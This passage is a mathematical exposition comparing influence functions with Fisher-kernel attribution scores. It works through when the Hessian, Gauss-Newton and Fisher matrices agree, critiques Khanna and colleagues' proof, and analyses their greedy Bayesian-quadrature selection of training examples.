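The influence score and the Fisher-kernel score agree whenever the Hessian $H$ equals the Fisher information matrix $F$. In linear, logistic and softmax regression, the two matrices are equal for any dataset. In a deep network, they differ by a term that depends on the model's errors on its training data and on how sharply its outputs curve as the parameters change. The empirical Fisher $\hat F$, which many attribution methods invert, is less closely related to $H$. Using it in place of $H$ can reverse the ranking of training examples, even in a regression with two parameters.

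### The information-matrix equality

Write $p$ for $p(y\mid x)$. The loss on an example is $-\log p$, so its gradient is $g=-\nabla p/p$. Differentiating again with the quotient rule gives

$$\nabla^2 L=g\,g^\top-\frac{\nabla^2 p}{p}.$$

The outer product $gg^\top$ is the quantity that $F$ and $\hat F$ average. The term $\nabla^2p/p$ contains the second derivatives of the probability itself. For a single example it is usually not zero, but its average is zero if the labels come from the model:

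$$\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla^2p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}=\nabla^2\sum_y p(y\mid x)=\nabla^2 1=0.$$

Weighting each label by its probability cancels the denominator, and the probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are. Taking the expectation of the Hessian of the loss therefore leaves only the outer product:

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim p}\big[\nabla^2L\big]=\mathbb E_{y\sim p}\big[g\,g^\top\big].$$

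This is the *information-matrix equality*. The average of its right-hand side over the training inputs is $F$. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) points out that $F$ is therefore an average of second derivatives of the loss, like $H$. But $H$ uses the labels in the training set, while $F$ uses labels that the model would produce.

For the coin with a 0.1 probability of heads, described by its log-odds, the second derivative of the loss is 0.09 for either outcome. The squared gradient is 0.81 for heads and 0.01 for tails, so the difference between the two, $\nabla^2p/p$, is 0.72 for heads and −0.08 for tails. Under the model, there are on average nine tails for every head, and in that proportion the differences cancel, since $0.1\times0.72=0.9\times0.08$. If half of the actual tosses are heads, the average squared gradient is 0.41, while the average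 second derivative is still 0.09. The econometrician Halbert White used this kind of gap to test whether a regression model is misspecified.

The equality alone does not make $H$ equal to $F$, because the training labels did not come from the model. But in the coin example $H$ and $F$ are both 0.09 even when half the tosses are heads. The second derivative is the same for heads and tails, so its average is the same over the training labels as over labels drawn from the model. Many common models share this property, at least in part.

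### Splitting the Hessian

Let $f(x,\theta)$ be the model's outputs, meaning the class scores of a classifier or the predicted mean of a regression. The parameters affect the loss only through these outputs. For training example $i$, let $D_i$ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, with one row per output. Let $r_i$ be the residual, the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and let $B_i$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The chain rule gives $g(z_i)=D_i^\top r_i$. Differentiating this product and averaging over the training set gives

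$$H=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i D_i^\top B_iD_i}_{G}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i\sum_k r_{i,k}\,\nabla^2f_k(x_i,\theta)}_{R}.$$

$G$ is the *Gauss-Newton matrix*. It includes the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs but not the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters, which is in the remainder $R$. $G$ is also the Hessian of the loss when the model is replaced by its linear approximation around the current parameters. If the loss is convex in the outputs, $G$ has no negative eigenvalues.

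The Fisher matrix has the same outer structure. $D_i$ does not depend on the label, so it comes out of the expectation:

$$F=\frac1n\sum_iD_i^\top\,\mathbb E_{y\sim p}\big[r_ir_i^\top\big]\,D_i.$$

So $G=F$ if $B_i$ equals the expected outer product of the residual, which is easy to check in the two most common cases.

The softmax residual from earlier is $r=p-e_y$, where $p$ is the vector of class probabilities and $e_y$ has a one in the position of the label and zeros elsewhere. Differentiating once more gives $B=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$, which does not depend on the label. When the label is drawn from $p$, the expected outer product of $p-e_y$ is the covariance matrix of $e_y$, which is also $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$. For example, the photograph from earlier has probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for fish, so the diagonal entry of $B$ for the cat score is $0.6\times0.4=0.24$.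 The residual for that score is −0.4 with probability 0.6 and 0.6 with probability 0.4, so its expected square is also $0.6\times0.16+0.4\times0.36=0.24$.

For a regression with Gaussian errors of variance 1, the loss is half the squared residual plus a constant. Its second derivative with respect to the prediction is 1, and the expected squared residual under the model is the variance, which is also 1.

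Martens shows that the match holds for any exponential-family distribution, including both of these, if the outputs are its *natural parameters*. For these parameters, the label appears in the log-likelihood only in a term that is linear in the outputs, so differentiating twice removes the label. The log-odds of a coin are a natural parameter. If we instead describe the coin by its probability of heads, which is not a natural parameter, the second derivative is 100 for heads and 1.23 for tails. With half of the tosses heads, $H$ is then 50.6, which matches $\hat F$ rather than $F=11.1$.

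The rule doesn't cover a network that predicts both a mean and a log-variance. Martens gives a case where the Hessian of this network's loss with respect to those two outputs has a negative eigenvalue. The loss isn't convex there, so the usual Gauss-Newton matrix is undefined, but $F$ is still defined and can replace it.

The equivalence also lets us compute $G$ without second derivatives. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes an estimator that draws labels from the model, computes the gradient of the loss at each label, and averages the outer product of each gradient with itself.

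### Models for which the scores are identical

In linear, logistic and softmax regression, the outputs are linear in the parameters. Their second derivatives are zero, so $R=0$ and

$$H=G=F,\qquad g(q)^\top H^{-1}g(z)=g(q)^\top F^{-1}g(z).$$

This holds even if the model is wrong, the dataset is small or training has not converged. In the ten-email spam filter, both matrices are $0.8\times0.2=0.16$. If the training objective includes a penalty on large weights, the objective's Hessian also includes the penalty's curvature, and one has to add the same term to $F$ to keep the scores equal.

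For these models, removing the training example that the Fisher kernel ranks as most similar to the query should also raise the query's loss the most, up to the linear approximation. Koh and Liang could have used either the Fisher information matrix or the Hessian for their logistic regressions on handwritten digits.

*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) uses $F^{-1}$ in the influence function for maximum likelihood in general. This is exact for the logistic regression in the paper's experiments, but for the convolutional network it is an approximation whose quality depends on $R$.

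### How large the remainder is in a network

Each entry of $R$ multiplies a residual by a second derivative of an output, so $R$ is small if the residuals are small or if the outputs are nearly linear in the parameters. Kunstner and colleagues bound the gap between $H$ and $G$ using the total size of the residuals and a limit on the outputs' curvature. Lev and Wilson (2024), in *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function*, use the same decomposition to justify replacing $H$ with $F$, and note that in many settings the remainder shrinks towards zero as training accuracy improves.

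This argument is stronger for regression than for classification. With squared error, $B_i$ stays at 1 however good the fit is, so $G$ keeps its size while $R$ vanishes. With a yes-or-no label to which the model gives probability $\pi$, the residual has size $1-\pi$, but $B_i=\pi(1-\pi)$ shrinks just as fast. As the model becomes certain, $H-G$ goes to zero, but so do $H$ and $G$. Attribution uses the inverse, so the relative difference between $H$ and $G$ matters, and a near-perfect fit to the labels does not by itself make that difference small.

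The remainder $R$ can also be small in very wide networks. In the *neural tangent kernel* regime, the parameters move so little during training that the outputs stay close to their linear approximation around the starting point. Hong and colleagues point out that $\nabla^2f$ is then close to zero throughout training, so $R$ is negligible even if some residuals are not. This depends on the network's initialisation and requires a small learning rate.

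It is tempting to think that networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) have no remainder at all. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it consists of two straight pieces. Martens concluded from this that the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix coincide wherever the Hessian exists. That is wrong for a network with more than one layer, because the weights of different layers multiply each other. Hong and colleagues give the example of $f=w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$. It is linear in each weight separately, but when the unit is active its mixed second derivative is $x$. If both weights and $x$ are 1 and the target is 0, then with half the squared residual as the loss,

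$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad H=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

$G$ and $H$ have the same diagonal entries, as Hong and colleagues show they must within each layer, but differ in the entries that couple the layers. The eigenvalues are 2 and 0 for $G$ and 3 and −1 for $H$.

A negative eigenvalue makes the influence score hard to interpret. If the gradient of a training example points exactly along the corresponding eigenvector, the example's influence score with itself is negative, which would mean that the model does better on the example if it never trains on it. Self-similarity under $F$ cannot be negative, because it is a squared length. The derivation of influence functions assumes a minimum, so it could not have used some of the curvature that is lost by dropping $R$.

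But $R$ can also add positive curvature, and discarding $R$ then loses information about how far the parameters would move. Hong and colleagues warn that the preference for $G$ comes from optimisation, where numerical stability matters most, and does not show that $R$ is irrelevant to influence.

The Hessian $H$ also lacks the Fisher matrix's invariance under reparameterization, as Martens notes. Changing the parameters adds a term to $H$ proportional to the gradient of the average loss. At an exact minimum this gradient is zero, so the influence score is as invariant as the Fisher kernel. For a network whose training stopped early, the influence score depends on the parameterization.

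### Why the empirical Fisher is a different object

The split through the outputs shows how much it matters that $\hat F$ uses the training labels. With half the squared residual as the loss and a single output,

$$F=\frac1n\sum_iD_i^\top D_i,\qquad \hat F=\frac1n\sum_ir_i^2\,D_i^\top D_i.$$

$\hat F$ weights each training input by its squared residual. Kunstner and colleagues point out that as a model fits its data better and the residuals shrink, $F$ approaches the Hessian and $\hat F$ approaches zero. This applies to the networks for which attribution is hardest, those with enough parameters to fit every training example. Their per-example gradients are close to zero, so $\hat F$ is too, although the Hessian generally isn't.

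Martens illustrates the scaling problem with a model that has one parameter, $f=\theta$, and one training target, 0. The loss is $\theta^2/2$, and its curvature is 1 everywhere. $F$ is also 1, but $\hat F=\theta^2$. Dividing the gradient $\theta$ by $F$ gives a step that reaches the minimum exactly. Dividing it by $\hat F$ instead gives $1/\theta$, which grows without limit as $\theta$ approaches the minimum at 0.

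The matrix $\hat F$ has the wrong relative scale between directions, which can change the ranking of training examples, whereas a wrong overall scale would not. Kunstner and colleagues compared the steps that the two matrices produce on small regression and classification problems. On a dataset of Boston house prices, the steps sometimes pointed in almost opposite directions.

One defence of $\hat F$ is that it is formally a Gauss-Newton matrix. The definition of $G$ depends on where one divides the model from the loss. If we treat the probability of the training label as the output and only the negative logarithm as the loss, the formula for $G$ gives $\hat F$. Kunstner and colleagues accept this algebra but argue that it doesn't justify $\hat F$. The Gauss-Newton matrix is a good approximation when the residuals can reach zero, but here the "residual" is the derivative of $-\log p$, which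 is $-1/p$, so it is never smaller than 1 in size. They propose adding to the definition that the residual must be able to reach zero, which excludes $\hat F$.

There is a further oddity in models with more parameters than training examples. If the per-example gradients are linearly independent, and one adds only a tiny amount of damping to make $\hat F$ invertible, the kernel values between training examples approach

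$$g(z_i)^\top\hat F^{-1}g(z_j)\to\begin{cases}n&\text{if }i=j,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

All training examples then have the same similarity to themselves and zero similarity to each other, even if they are near-duplicates. Whitening by $\hat F$ has removed all the information about which training examples resemble each other. Larger damping restores some of it.

$\hat F$ can still be useful for optimisation. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that optimisers based on it may work because it measures how noisy the gradient is in each direction, so dividing by it shortens steps where the noise is high. Shortening those steps is reasonable when training on small random batches, but attribution needs the curvature.

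### Eight points that reverse the ranking

A small linear regression with two parameters shows the effect on attribution. The model is $f=\theta^\top x$, and the loss is half the squared residual. Four training points have input $(1,0)$ and targets $+1,+1,-1,-1$. Another four have input $(0,1)$ and targets $+0.1,+0.1,-0.1,-0.1$. The targets cancel within each group, so the best fit is $\hat\theta=(0,0)$ and the model predicts zero for every input. The query has input $(1,1)$ and target 1.

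Compare one of the points with target $+1$ and one of those with target $+0.1$. Their gradients are $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-0.1)$, and the query's gradient is $(-1,-1)$. Each input direction appears in half of the points, so

$$H=F=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat F=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.005\end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom-right entry of $\hat F$ is 1/100 of that of $F$ because the squared residuals there are 0.01 instead of 1.

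| | Point with target +1 | Point with target +0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 1 | 0.1 |
| Score with $H$ or $F$ | 2 | 0.2 |
| Score with $\hat F$ | 2 | 20 |
| Rise in the query's loss after retraining without the point | 0.389 | 0.034 |

Removing the point with target $+1$ leaves $+1,-1,-1$ in its group, so the first parameter moves to $-1/3$ and the query's loss rises from 0.5 to 0.889. Removing the point with target $+0.1$ moves the other parameter a tenth as much. Dividing the scores by $n=8$ gives the predicted changes in loss. With $H$ or $F$, these are 0.25 and 0.025. Both are too low, because deleting one of four points is a large change, but their order is right and their ratio is roughly right. With $\hat F$, the predictions are 0.25 and 2.5, which puts the less important point first and overstates its effect more than seventyfold.

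The mismatch comes from the errors, which have the same variance everywhere under the model but are actually ten times larger along one input direction than along the other. Where the errors are small, they make $\hat F$ small too, as if the loss were flat in that direction. As in the coin example, more data would not remove the mismatch.

Damping, which means inverting $\hat F+\lambda I$ instead of $\hat F$, restores the correct order once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.05. At $\lambda=0.1$ the scores are 1.67 and 0.95, still much too close together. This may partly explain why methods based on $\hat F$ give sensible rankings in practice. With enough damping, any of these scores approaches a multiple of the gradient dot product, which ranks the points correctly in this example.

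### Are influence functions a special case of the Fisher-kernel method?

Khanna and colleagues claim that influence functions are a special case of their Fisher-kernel method. They argue for this in Proposition 3 of the October 2018 version of their paper, and they repeat the claim in the abstract of the version published at the AISTATS conference in 2019.

When the loss is a negative log-likelihood, Khanna and colleagues presumably mean that the Hessian $H$ equals $\hat F$, the average outer product of the per-example gradients, since the last line of their proof sums products over individual examples. As written, their proposition defines each entry of $H$ as the product of two derivatives of the average training loss. This cannot be right, because those derivatives are all zero at the trained parameters, which would make $H$ zero too.

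The proof starts from the fact that training has reached a minimum, so the gradient of the total loss is zero:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\sum_t-\log p(z_t,\hat\theta)=0.$$

It then differentiates both sides with respect to another parameter:

$$\nabla_{\theta_j}\nabla_{\theta_i}\sum_t-\log p(z_t,\hat\theta)=0.$$

This step is wrong because the gradient is zero at $\hat\theta$ but not throughout a neighbourhood of it, so its derivative there need not be zero. For example, $\theta^2/2$ has slope zero at $\theta=0$ but second derivative 1. The left-hand side of the new equation is $n$ times the Hessian, so the step in effect assumes that the loss has no curvature at its minimum, in which case the inverse in the influence function would not exist.

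From there, the quotient rule leads to the final line of the proof:

$$\sum_t\frac{\nabla_{\theta_i}\nabla_{\theta_j}p(z_t,\hat\theta)}{p(z_t,\hat\theta)}=\sum_t\frac{\nabla_{\theta_i}p(z_t,\hat\theta)\,\nabla_{\theta_j}p(z_t,\hat\theta)}{p(z_t,\hat\theta)^2}.$$

The result would not follow from this equation even if the equation were true, although Khanna and colleagues write that it follows directly. The Hessian is the right side minus the left side, divided by $n$, so it equals $\hat F$ only if the left side is zero. But the equation makes the two sides equal, which would make the Hessian zero. The equation also fails in the ten-email spam filter, where dividing each side by ten gives 0 on the left and 0.16 on the right.

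The eight-point regression is a counterexample to the proposition, so repairing the proof would not make the proposition true. The regression's loss is a negative log-likelihood (up to a constant) and its parameters are at an exact minimum, yet $H$ and $\hat F$ differ by a factor of 100 in one entry. The proof needs the information-matrix equality, which removes the second derivatives of $p$ by averaging over the model's labels instead of the training labels. *DataInf* (2023), an attribution method for fine-tuned language models, similarly replaces the Hessian with the average outer product of gradients at the training labels. It cites Bartlett's second identity, which is another name for the information-matrix equality.

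Khanna and colleagues also name the wrong kernel. They state that influence functions match their method with the *practical* Fisher kernel, the plain gradient dot product. But the influence score contains $H^{-1}$, so an argument that $H$ equals some kind of Fisher matrix supports a match with the full kernel, which contains that matrix's inverse. The dot product gives the same ranking as the influence score for every query only if $H$ is a multiple of the identity, as it happens to be in the eight-point example. In Koh and Liang's test with handwritten 1s and 7s, leaving out $H^{-1}$ changed which images counted as helpful.

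There is also a gap between the kernel and the method that uses it. For one query $q$ and one training example to be selected, the objective of Khanna and colleagues reduces to

$$\frac{K(q,z)^2}{K(z,z)},$$

the squared score divided by the self-similarity of $z$. Squaring removes the sign, so a harmful example can win as easily as a helpful one. Dividing by the self-similarity removes the advantage of long gradients. In the eight-point example, this objective equals 2 for all eight training points. It cannot distinguish the point whose removal raises the query's loss by 0.389 from the one that raises it by 0.034, or either of them from the points that hurt. The square root of this ratio is the size of one of the scores that Barshan and colleagues later proposed as an alternative to the influence score, precisely because it ranks examples differently.

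Khanna and colleagues offer another interpretation, in which the most influential training example is the one closest to the query in the kernel's feature space. The squared distance in that space is $K(q,q)-2K(q,z)+K(z,z)$. Minimising it is the same as maximising $K(q,z)$ only if every candidate has the same self-similarity $K(z,z)$, but outliers have much larger self-similarity than typical examples.

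The corrected result is narrower. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the outputs are natural parameters, then $H=F+R$. When the outputs are linear in the parameters, $R=0$ and the influence score equals the full Fisher-kernel score. When $R$ is small compared with $F$, the scores are close. The objective above selects the same single example as the influence score only under further conditions, such as equal self-similarity and no large negative scores. For such models, Khanna and colleagues' practical conclusion that first derivatives are enough still holds, provided that one takes them at labels from the model.

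### What methods called influence functions invert

For deep networks, researchers often cannot choose $H$ over $F$, because the Hessian often has no usable inverse. Zhu and Cangelosi explain that researchers therefore replace it with $G+\lambda I$, which always has one. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) makes this replacement to use the final parameters of a model that has not fully converged. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* derives its scores with $H$ but computes them with a damped Gauss-Newton matrix. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) computed influence for models of up to 52 billion parameters with a Kronecker-factored approximation of each layer's Gauss-Newton or Fisher matrix.

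Language models use softmax with cross-entropy, so $G=F$ and these methods all compute some approximation of

$$g(q)^\top(F+\lambda I)^{-1}g(z).$$

That is a damped Fisher-kernel score. Lev and Wilson name the Fisher matrix in the title of their method, but most others keep the name "influence function", which describes the score's purpose better than it describes the formula.

The score has a causal meaning of its own if training has reached a point where the average gradient is zero. $G$ is the Hessian of the training loss after replacing the network with its linear approximation, so inverting $G+\lambda I$ gives that linear model's influence function, with a penalty for moving the parameters away from their trained values. The score then estimates how reweighting a training example would change the query's loss if the network's outputs responded linearly to its parameters. How well this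 predicts the effect of retraining the real network has to be tested experimentally.

Damping also makes the Fisher kernel depend on how the model is parameterized, because $\lambda I$ penalizes a unit change in every parameter equally. The undamped kernel doesn't have this dependence. In directions where the eigenvalues of $F$ are far below $\lambda$, the damped score stops rescaling the gradients and behaves like a dot product. Two methods that both invert $F+\lambda I$ can therefore rank the training data differently just because they use different values of $\lambda$.

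According to Lev and Wilson, however, many influence methods that use a Fisher matrix use only the empirical one. Kunstner and colleagues add that programmers have reimplemented K-FAC, the best-known Kronecker-factored method, with $\hat F$, although its inventors designed it for $F$.

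## How does the Fisher-kernel method choose a set of examples to explain many predictions?

The scores so far compare one query with one training example. Someone debugging a model often has a group of errors to explain, such as all the 4s and 9s that a digit classifier misclassifies, and wants a short list of training examples that accounts for them. Taking the highest-scoring examples works badly because they are often near-copies of each other.

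Khanna and colleagues choose the training examples as a set. They average the queries' gradients, rescaled by the Fisher matrix, and look for a few training examples whose rescaled gradients together match that average as closely as possible. The method skips exact copies of examples already chosen because they add nothing. The idea comes from Bayesian quadrature, a statistical technique for estimating averages.

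### Bayesian quadrature

Suppose we want to estimate a country's average temperature with ten thermometers. The Monte Carlo approach is to place them at random and weight every reading equally. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of thermometers, and if four land in one city, that city gets 40% of the weight.

Bayesian quadrature also uses the fact that nearby places have similar temperatures. It treats the unknown function $f$ (here, how far each place is from a typical temperature) as random and gives it a *Gaussian process* prior. This means that the values of $f$ at any set of points have a joint normal distribution, with mean zero and with covariances given by a kernel $k(x,x')$. The kernel often depends only on distance, as does the squared exponential kernel in a worked example in *Bayesian Quadrature* (2026). After we measure $f$ at points $x_1,\dots,x_k$, the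 usual rules for normal distributions give an estimate of its average over a distribution $p$:

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim p}[f(x)]\approx\sum_i w_i f(x_i),\qquad w=K^{-1}\mathbf z,\qquad \mathbf z_i=\mathbb E_{x\sim p}\,k(x,x_i).$$

$K$ is the matrix of kernel values between the measured points. The entry $\mathbf z_i$ (bold, to distinguish it from a training example $z$) measures how representative $x_i$ is of $p$. Multiplying by $K^{-1}$ corrects for overlap, so four thermometers in one city together get roughly the weight of one.

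The same rules give the variance that remains after the measurements:

$$\mathbb E_{x,x'\sim p}\,k(x,x')-\mathbf z^\top K^{-1}\mathbf z.$$

Huszár and Duvenaud (2012) point out in *Optimally-Weighted Herding is Bayesian Quadrature* that the variance depends on where the thermometers are but not on their readings. We can therefore choose the locations before measuring anything. *Sequential Bayesian quadrature* adds one point at a time, always the one that reduces the variance the most. In one of their examples, eight points chosen this way represented a distribution as well as 20 points from kernel herding, a related method that gives all points equal weight. The best weights need not add up to one, and some can be negative.

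*Bayesian policy gradient and actor-critic algorithms* (2026) notes that Bayesian quadrature can use points from anywhere, whereas Monte Carlo needs samples from $p$ itself. Khanna and colleagues rely on this property because their points are training examples, while $p$ is the set of queries.

### The objective as a projection

Take $m$ queries $q_1,\dots,q_m$ and use the Fisher kernel $K(\cdot,\cdot)$ as the covariance. The entry $\mathbf z_i$ is then the average Fisher-kernel score of training example $z_i$ over the queries. The first term of the variance is the same whatever we select, so minimising the variance means choosing the set $S$ that maximises

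$$Q(S)=\mathbf z_S^\top K_{SS}^{-1}\,\mathbf z_S,$$

where the subscripts restrict the vector and the matrix to the examples in $S$.

In the random-shift interpretation from earlier, the kernel is the covariance of small changes in log-likelihood. Knowing the changes for the examples in $S$ lets us partly predict the average change for the queries, and $Q(S)$ is the amount of variance in that average that we can predict. This derivation doesn't involve removing examples or retraining the model.

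There is also a geometric reading. Write $v(z)=F^{-1/2}g(z)$ for the rescaled gradient, so that the Fisher kernel is the dot product of two such vectors, and let $\bar v$ be the average of $v(q_j)$ over the queries. If we try to build $\bar v$ out of the selected training examples, the squared error is

$$\Big\|\bar v-\sum_{i\in S}w_i\,v(z_i)\Big\|^2=\|\bar v\|^2-2\,w^\top\mathbf z_S+w^\top K_{SS}\,w.$$

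This is smallest at the quadrature weights, $w=K_{SS}^{-1}\mathbf z_S$, where it equals $\|\bar v\|^2-Q(S)$. So $Q(S)$ is the squared length of the projection of $\bar v$ onto the span of the selected examples.

*Submodular meets Spectral* (Das and Kempe, 2011) studies the same expression in linear regression, where it is $R^2$, the share of an outcome's variance that a subset of the variables explains. The Fisher-kernel method replaces the variables with training examples and the outcome with the mean query.

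Queries with opposite gradients cancel when only the mean is used. Suppose a classifier gives probability 0.7 to "9" for a true 4, and 0.7 to "4" for a true 9. The residuals on the outputs for 4 and 9 are $(-0.7,\,0.7)$ and $(0.7,\,-0.7)$. If the two images have similar last-layer inputs, their gradients in that layer nearly cancel, and the mean query retains little of either error. Projecting each query separately and adding up the squared lengths of the projections would avoid this. Das and Kempe analyse a closely related problem, dictionary selection, in which one set of variables has to predict several outcomes.

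### Three candidates

Suppose the mean query is $\bar v=(1,\,0.8,\,0)$ and there are three rescaled candidates, $a=(1,\,0,\,0.1)$, $b=(1,\,0,\,0)$ and $c=(0,\,1,\,0.5)$. Their scores, which are their dot products with the mean query, are 1, 1 and 0.8. If we pick the two examples with the highest scores, we get $a$ and $b$, which are nearly the same.

The greedy method first compares the candidates individually by dividing each one's squared score by its self-similarity. This gives 0.990 for $a$, 1 for $b$ and 0.512 for $c$, so the method picks $b$, which fully covers the first component of the mean query. Adding $a$ would then gain nothing, while adding $c$ would gain 0.512, so the method picks $c$ second.

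| Pair | Weights | Objective | Share of the mean query's squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ (top two scores) | 0 and 1 | 1.000 | 61% |
| $a$ and $c$ | 0.96 and 0.60 | 1.442 | 88% |
| $b$ and $c$ (greedy) | 1 and 0.64 | 1.512 | 92% |

The greedy pair is also the best pair. That does not always happen with larger pools.

### Adding one example at a time

Finding the best set is NP-hard, as Das and Kempe note for the regression version, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. There are more than $10^{800}$ ways to choose 300 images out of 60,000. The greedy method avoids searching them all by keeping its earlier picks and testing each remaining candidate as the next one.

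If it computed a new matrix inverse for every candidate, this would still be slow. But adding a candidate $z$ only adds one row and one column to $K_{SS}$. Let $\mathbf b$ be the vector of kernel values between $z$ and the examples already selected, and define $u=K_{SS}^{-1}\mathbf b$ and $d=K(z,z)-\mathbf b^\top u$. The inverse of the enlarged matrix is then

$$\begin{pmatrix}K_{SS}&\mathbf b\\ \mathbf b^\top&K(z,z)\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}K_{SS}^{-1}+uu^\top/d&-u/d\\-u^\top/d&1/d\end{pmatrix}.$$

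Substituting this into the objective gives the gain from adding $z$:

$$Q(S\cup\{z\})-Q(S)=\frac{\big(\mathbf z_z-u^\top\mathbf z_S\big)^2}{d},$$

where $\mathbf z_z$ is the candidate's own average score. The numerator squares the part of that score that the selected examples do not already account for, and $d$ is the squared length of the part of $v(z)$ that lies outside their span. Pronzato (2021), in *Performance analysis of greedy algorithms for minimising a Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, derives the same formula.

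Khanna and colleagues print the block inverse without its two minus signs, presumably a misprint. A correct implementation needs them. With plus signs, the term $(1-1)^2/0.01=0$ for adding $a$ to $b$ becomes $(1+1)^2/0.01=400$, and the algorithm would favour duplicates.

Computing the average scores takes time proportional to the number of queries times the number of training examples, $n$. Selecting $k$ examples with the Fisher-kernel method then takes time of order $k^3n$. Pronzato reduces this to $k^2n$ by updating the products $u$ at each step instead of recomputing them. Selecting 300 examples from 60,000 images then takes about 5 billion operations instead of 1.6 trillion.

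Memory is a tighter limit, since the published algorithm stores the kernel value for every pair of training examples, which is 3.6 billion numbers for 60,000 images. Most of these are unnecessary because the formula for the gain uses only the self-similarities and the kernel values between selected examples and candidates, or about 18 million numbers for 300 selections.

Khanna and colleagues also list faster variants. Matching pursuit takes the candidate with the largest dot product with the unexplained part of the mean query, without dividing by $d$, and needs on the order of $k^2n$ operations. They take two others from *Scalable Greedy Feature Selection via Weak Submodularity* (2017). One tests only a random sample of candidates at each step, and the other divides the candidates among several machines.

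### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Guarantees for greedy selection usually depend on diminishing returns. A set function has this property, called *submodularity*, if adding an item to a set never increases the function more than adding it to a subset of that set. If the function also never decreases as the set grows, greedy selection reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best value possible with the same number of items.

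$Q$ is not submodular, as the three candidates show. Adding $a$ to $\{b\}$ gains nothing, but adding $a$ to $\{b, c\}$ gains 0.128, because $c$ has an unwanted third component that the tiny difference between $a$ and $b$ can cancel. With weights of −4 for $a$, 5 for $b$ and 0.8 for $c$, the three examples reproduce the mean query exactly. A person would learn little from this list, because two of its examples are nearly identical and have large opposite weights. So the method discourages duplicates but doesn't rule them out.

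Das and Kempe handle such cases with the *submodularity ratio* $\gamma$, the smallest ratio of the summed gains from adding several items separately to the gain from adding them together. For instance, starting from $b$, adding $a$ alone gains 0, adding $c$ alone gains 0.512, and adding both gains 0.64, so the ratio is 0.8. Greedy selection reaches at least $1-e^{-\gamma}$ of the best value. *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues, 2016) gives a much weaker guarantee of $\gamma/k$ for ranking candidates by their individual gains.

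The theorem of Khanna and colleagues builds on these results. Let $S^*$ be the best set of $r$ examples. Let $e_{\min}$ be the smallest eigenvalue of any kernel matrix for $2r$ training examples, and $e_{\max}$ the largest for any $r+1$. If the greedy method selects

$$k\ \ge\ \frac{e_{\max}}{e_{\min}}\;r\,\log\frac1\epsilon$$

examples, then $Q(S)\ge(1-\epsilon)\,Q(S^*)$. The shortfall thus shrinks exponentially as the method selects more examples than the set it is competing with.

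Real training sets contain many near-duplicates, which make this guarantee nearly useless. The kernel matrix of $a$ and $b$ has eigenvalues of 2.005 and 0.005, a ratio of 402. The theorem requires 279 selections from a pool of three to guarantee half the value of the best single example, even though the greedy method finds that example on its first step.

The eigenvalue condition also looks too weak for long runs. The theorem rests on a result by Elenberg and colleagues, which needs a ratio that holds for the whole greedy set plus $r$ more examples. The relevant matrices therefore have size $k+r$, which equals $2r$ only when $k=r$. The smallest eigenvalue cannot rise as the matrices grow, and Elenberg and colleagues warn that for this reason the bound may not approach 1 however long the algorithm runs. When $k+r$ exceeds the number of model parameters, the smallest eigenvalue is zero and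 the theorem gives no guarantee.

In practice, greedy selection often does much better than this. Das and Kempe found that it performed well on datasets with nearly singular matrices, where the submodularity ratio was much larger than the smallest eigenvalue. Pronzato proved a guarantee that does not involve the smallest eigenvalue, but with slower convergence, as the error is of order $1/k$. This guarantee requires a kernel under which distinct points are always linearly independent. A Fisher kernel does not meet that condition once there are more examples than parameters.

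### One query and one training example

With one query and one selection, the objective is the squared score divided by the self-similarity, as in the earlier comparison with influence functions. That ratio is proportional to a squared cosine:

$$Q(\{z\})=\frac{K(q,z)^2}{K(z,z)}=K(q,q)\,\cos^2\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between $v(q)$ and $v(z)$. The factor $K(q,q)$ is the same for all candidates. So the method selects the training example whose rescaled gradient lies closest to the line through the query's gradient, whether it points the same way or the opposite way.

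This has an odd consequence for models with two classes. Their per-example gradient is always a single number times the derivative of the log-odds:

$$g(z)=-y\,(1-\pi)\,\nabla_\theta\,\eta(x),$$

where $\eta(x)$ is the log-odds that the model gives to input $x$, $y=\pm1$ is the label, and $\pi$ is the probability of that label. Changing the label flips the gradient and changes its length, but leaves it on the same line. So the objective does not depend on the example's label or on how well the model fits it, except through their effect on the trained parameters. The same is true for larger sets, because $Q(S)$ depends only on the span of the selected gradients.

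Suppose a training email has exactly the same words as a spam query, and the model gives it a spam probability of 0.9. If its label is "spam", its gradient is $-0.1x$ and its influence score is positive, so it helps. If it is mislabelled "not spam", its gradient is $+0.9x$ and its influence score is negative and nine times as large. The objective is the same in both cases. With three or more classes, changing the label also changes the direction of the residual, so the label does affect the objective.

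So this case does not reduce to influence functions even when $H=F$, contrary to Khanna and colleagues' claim, because the influence score is the cosine multiplied by both lengths. The two rankings are the same if all candidates have the same self-similarity and none has a negative score.

Restricting the weights to be non-negative would make the objective account for sign, because for a single selection it would be zero for every harmful example. The objective would still not depend on the length of the gradient, which matters when choosing between raw and normalised scores. *ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) selects representative examples under this restriction and accepts any positive definite kernel.

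### Removing misleading digits

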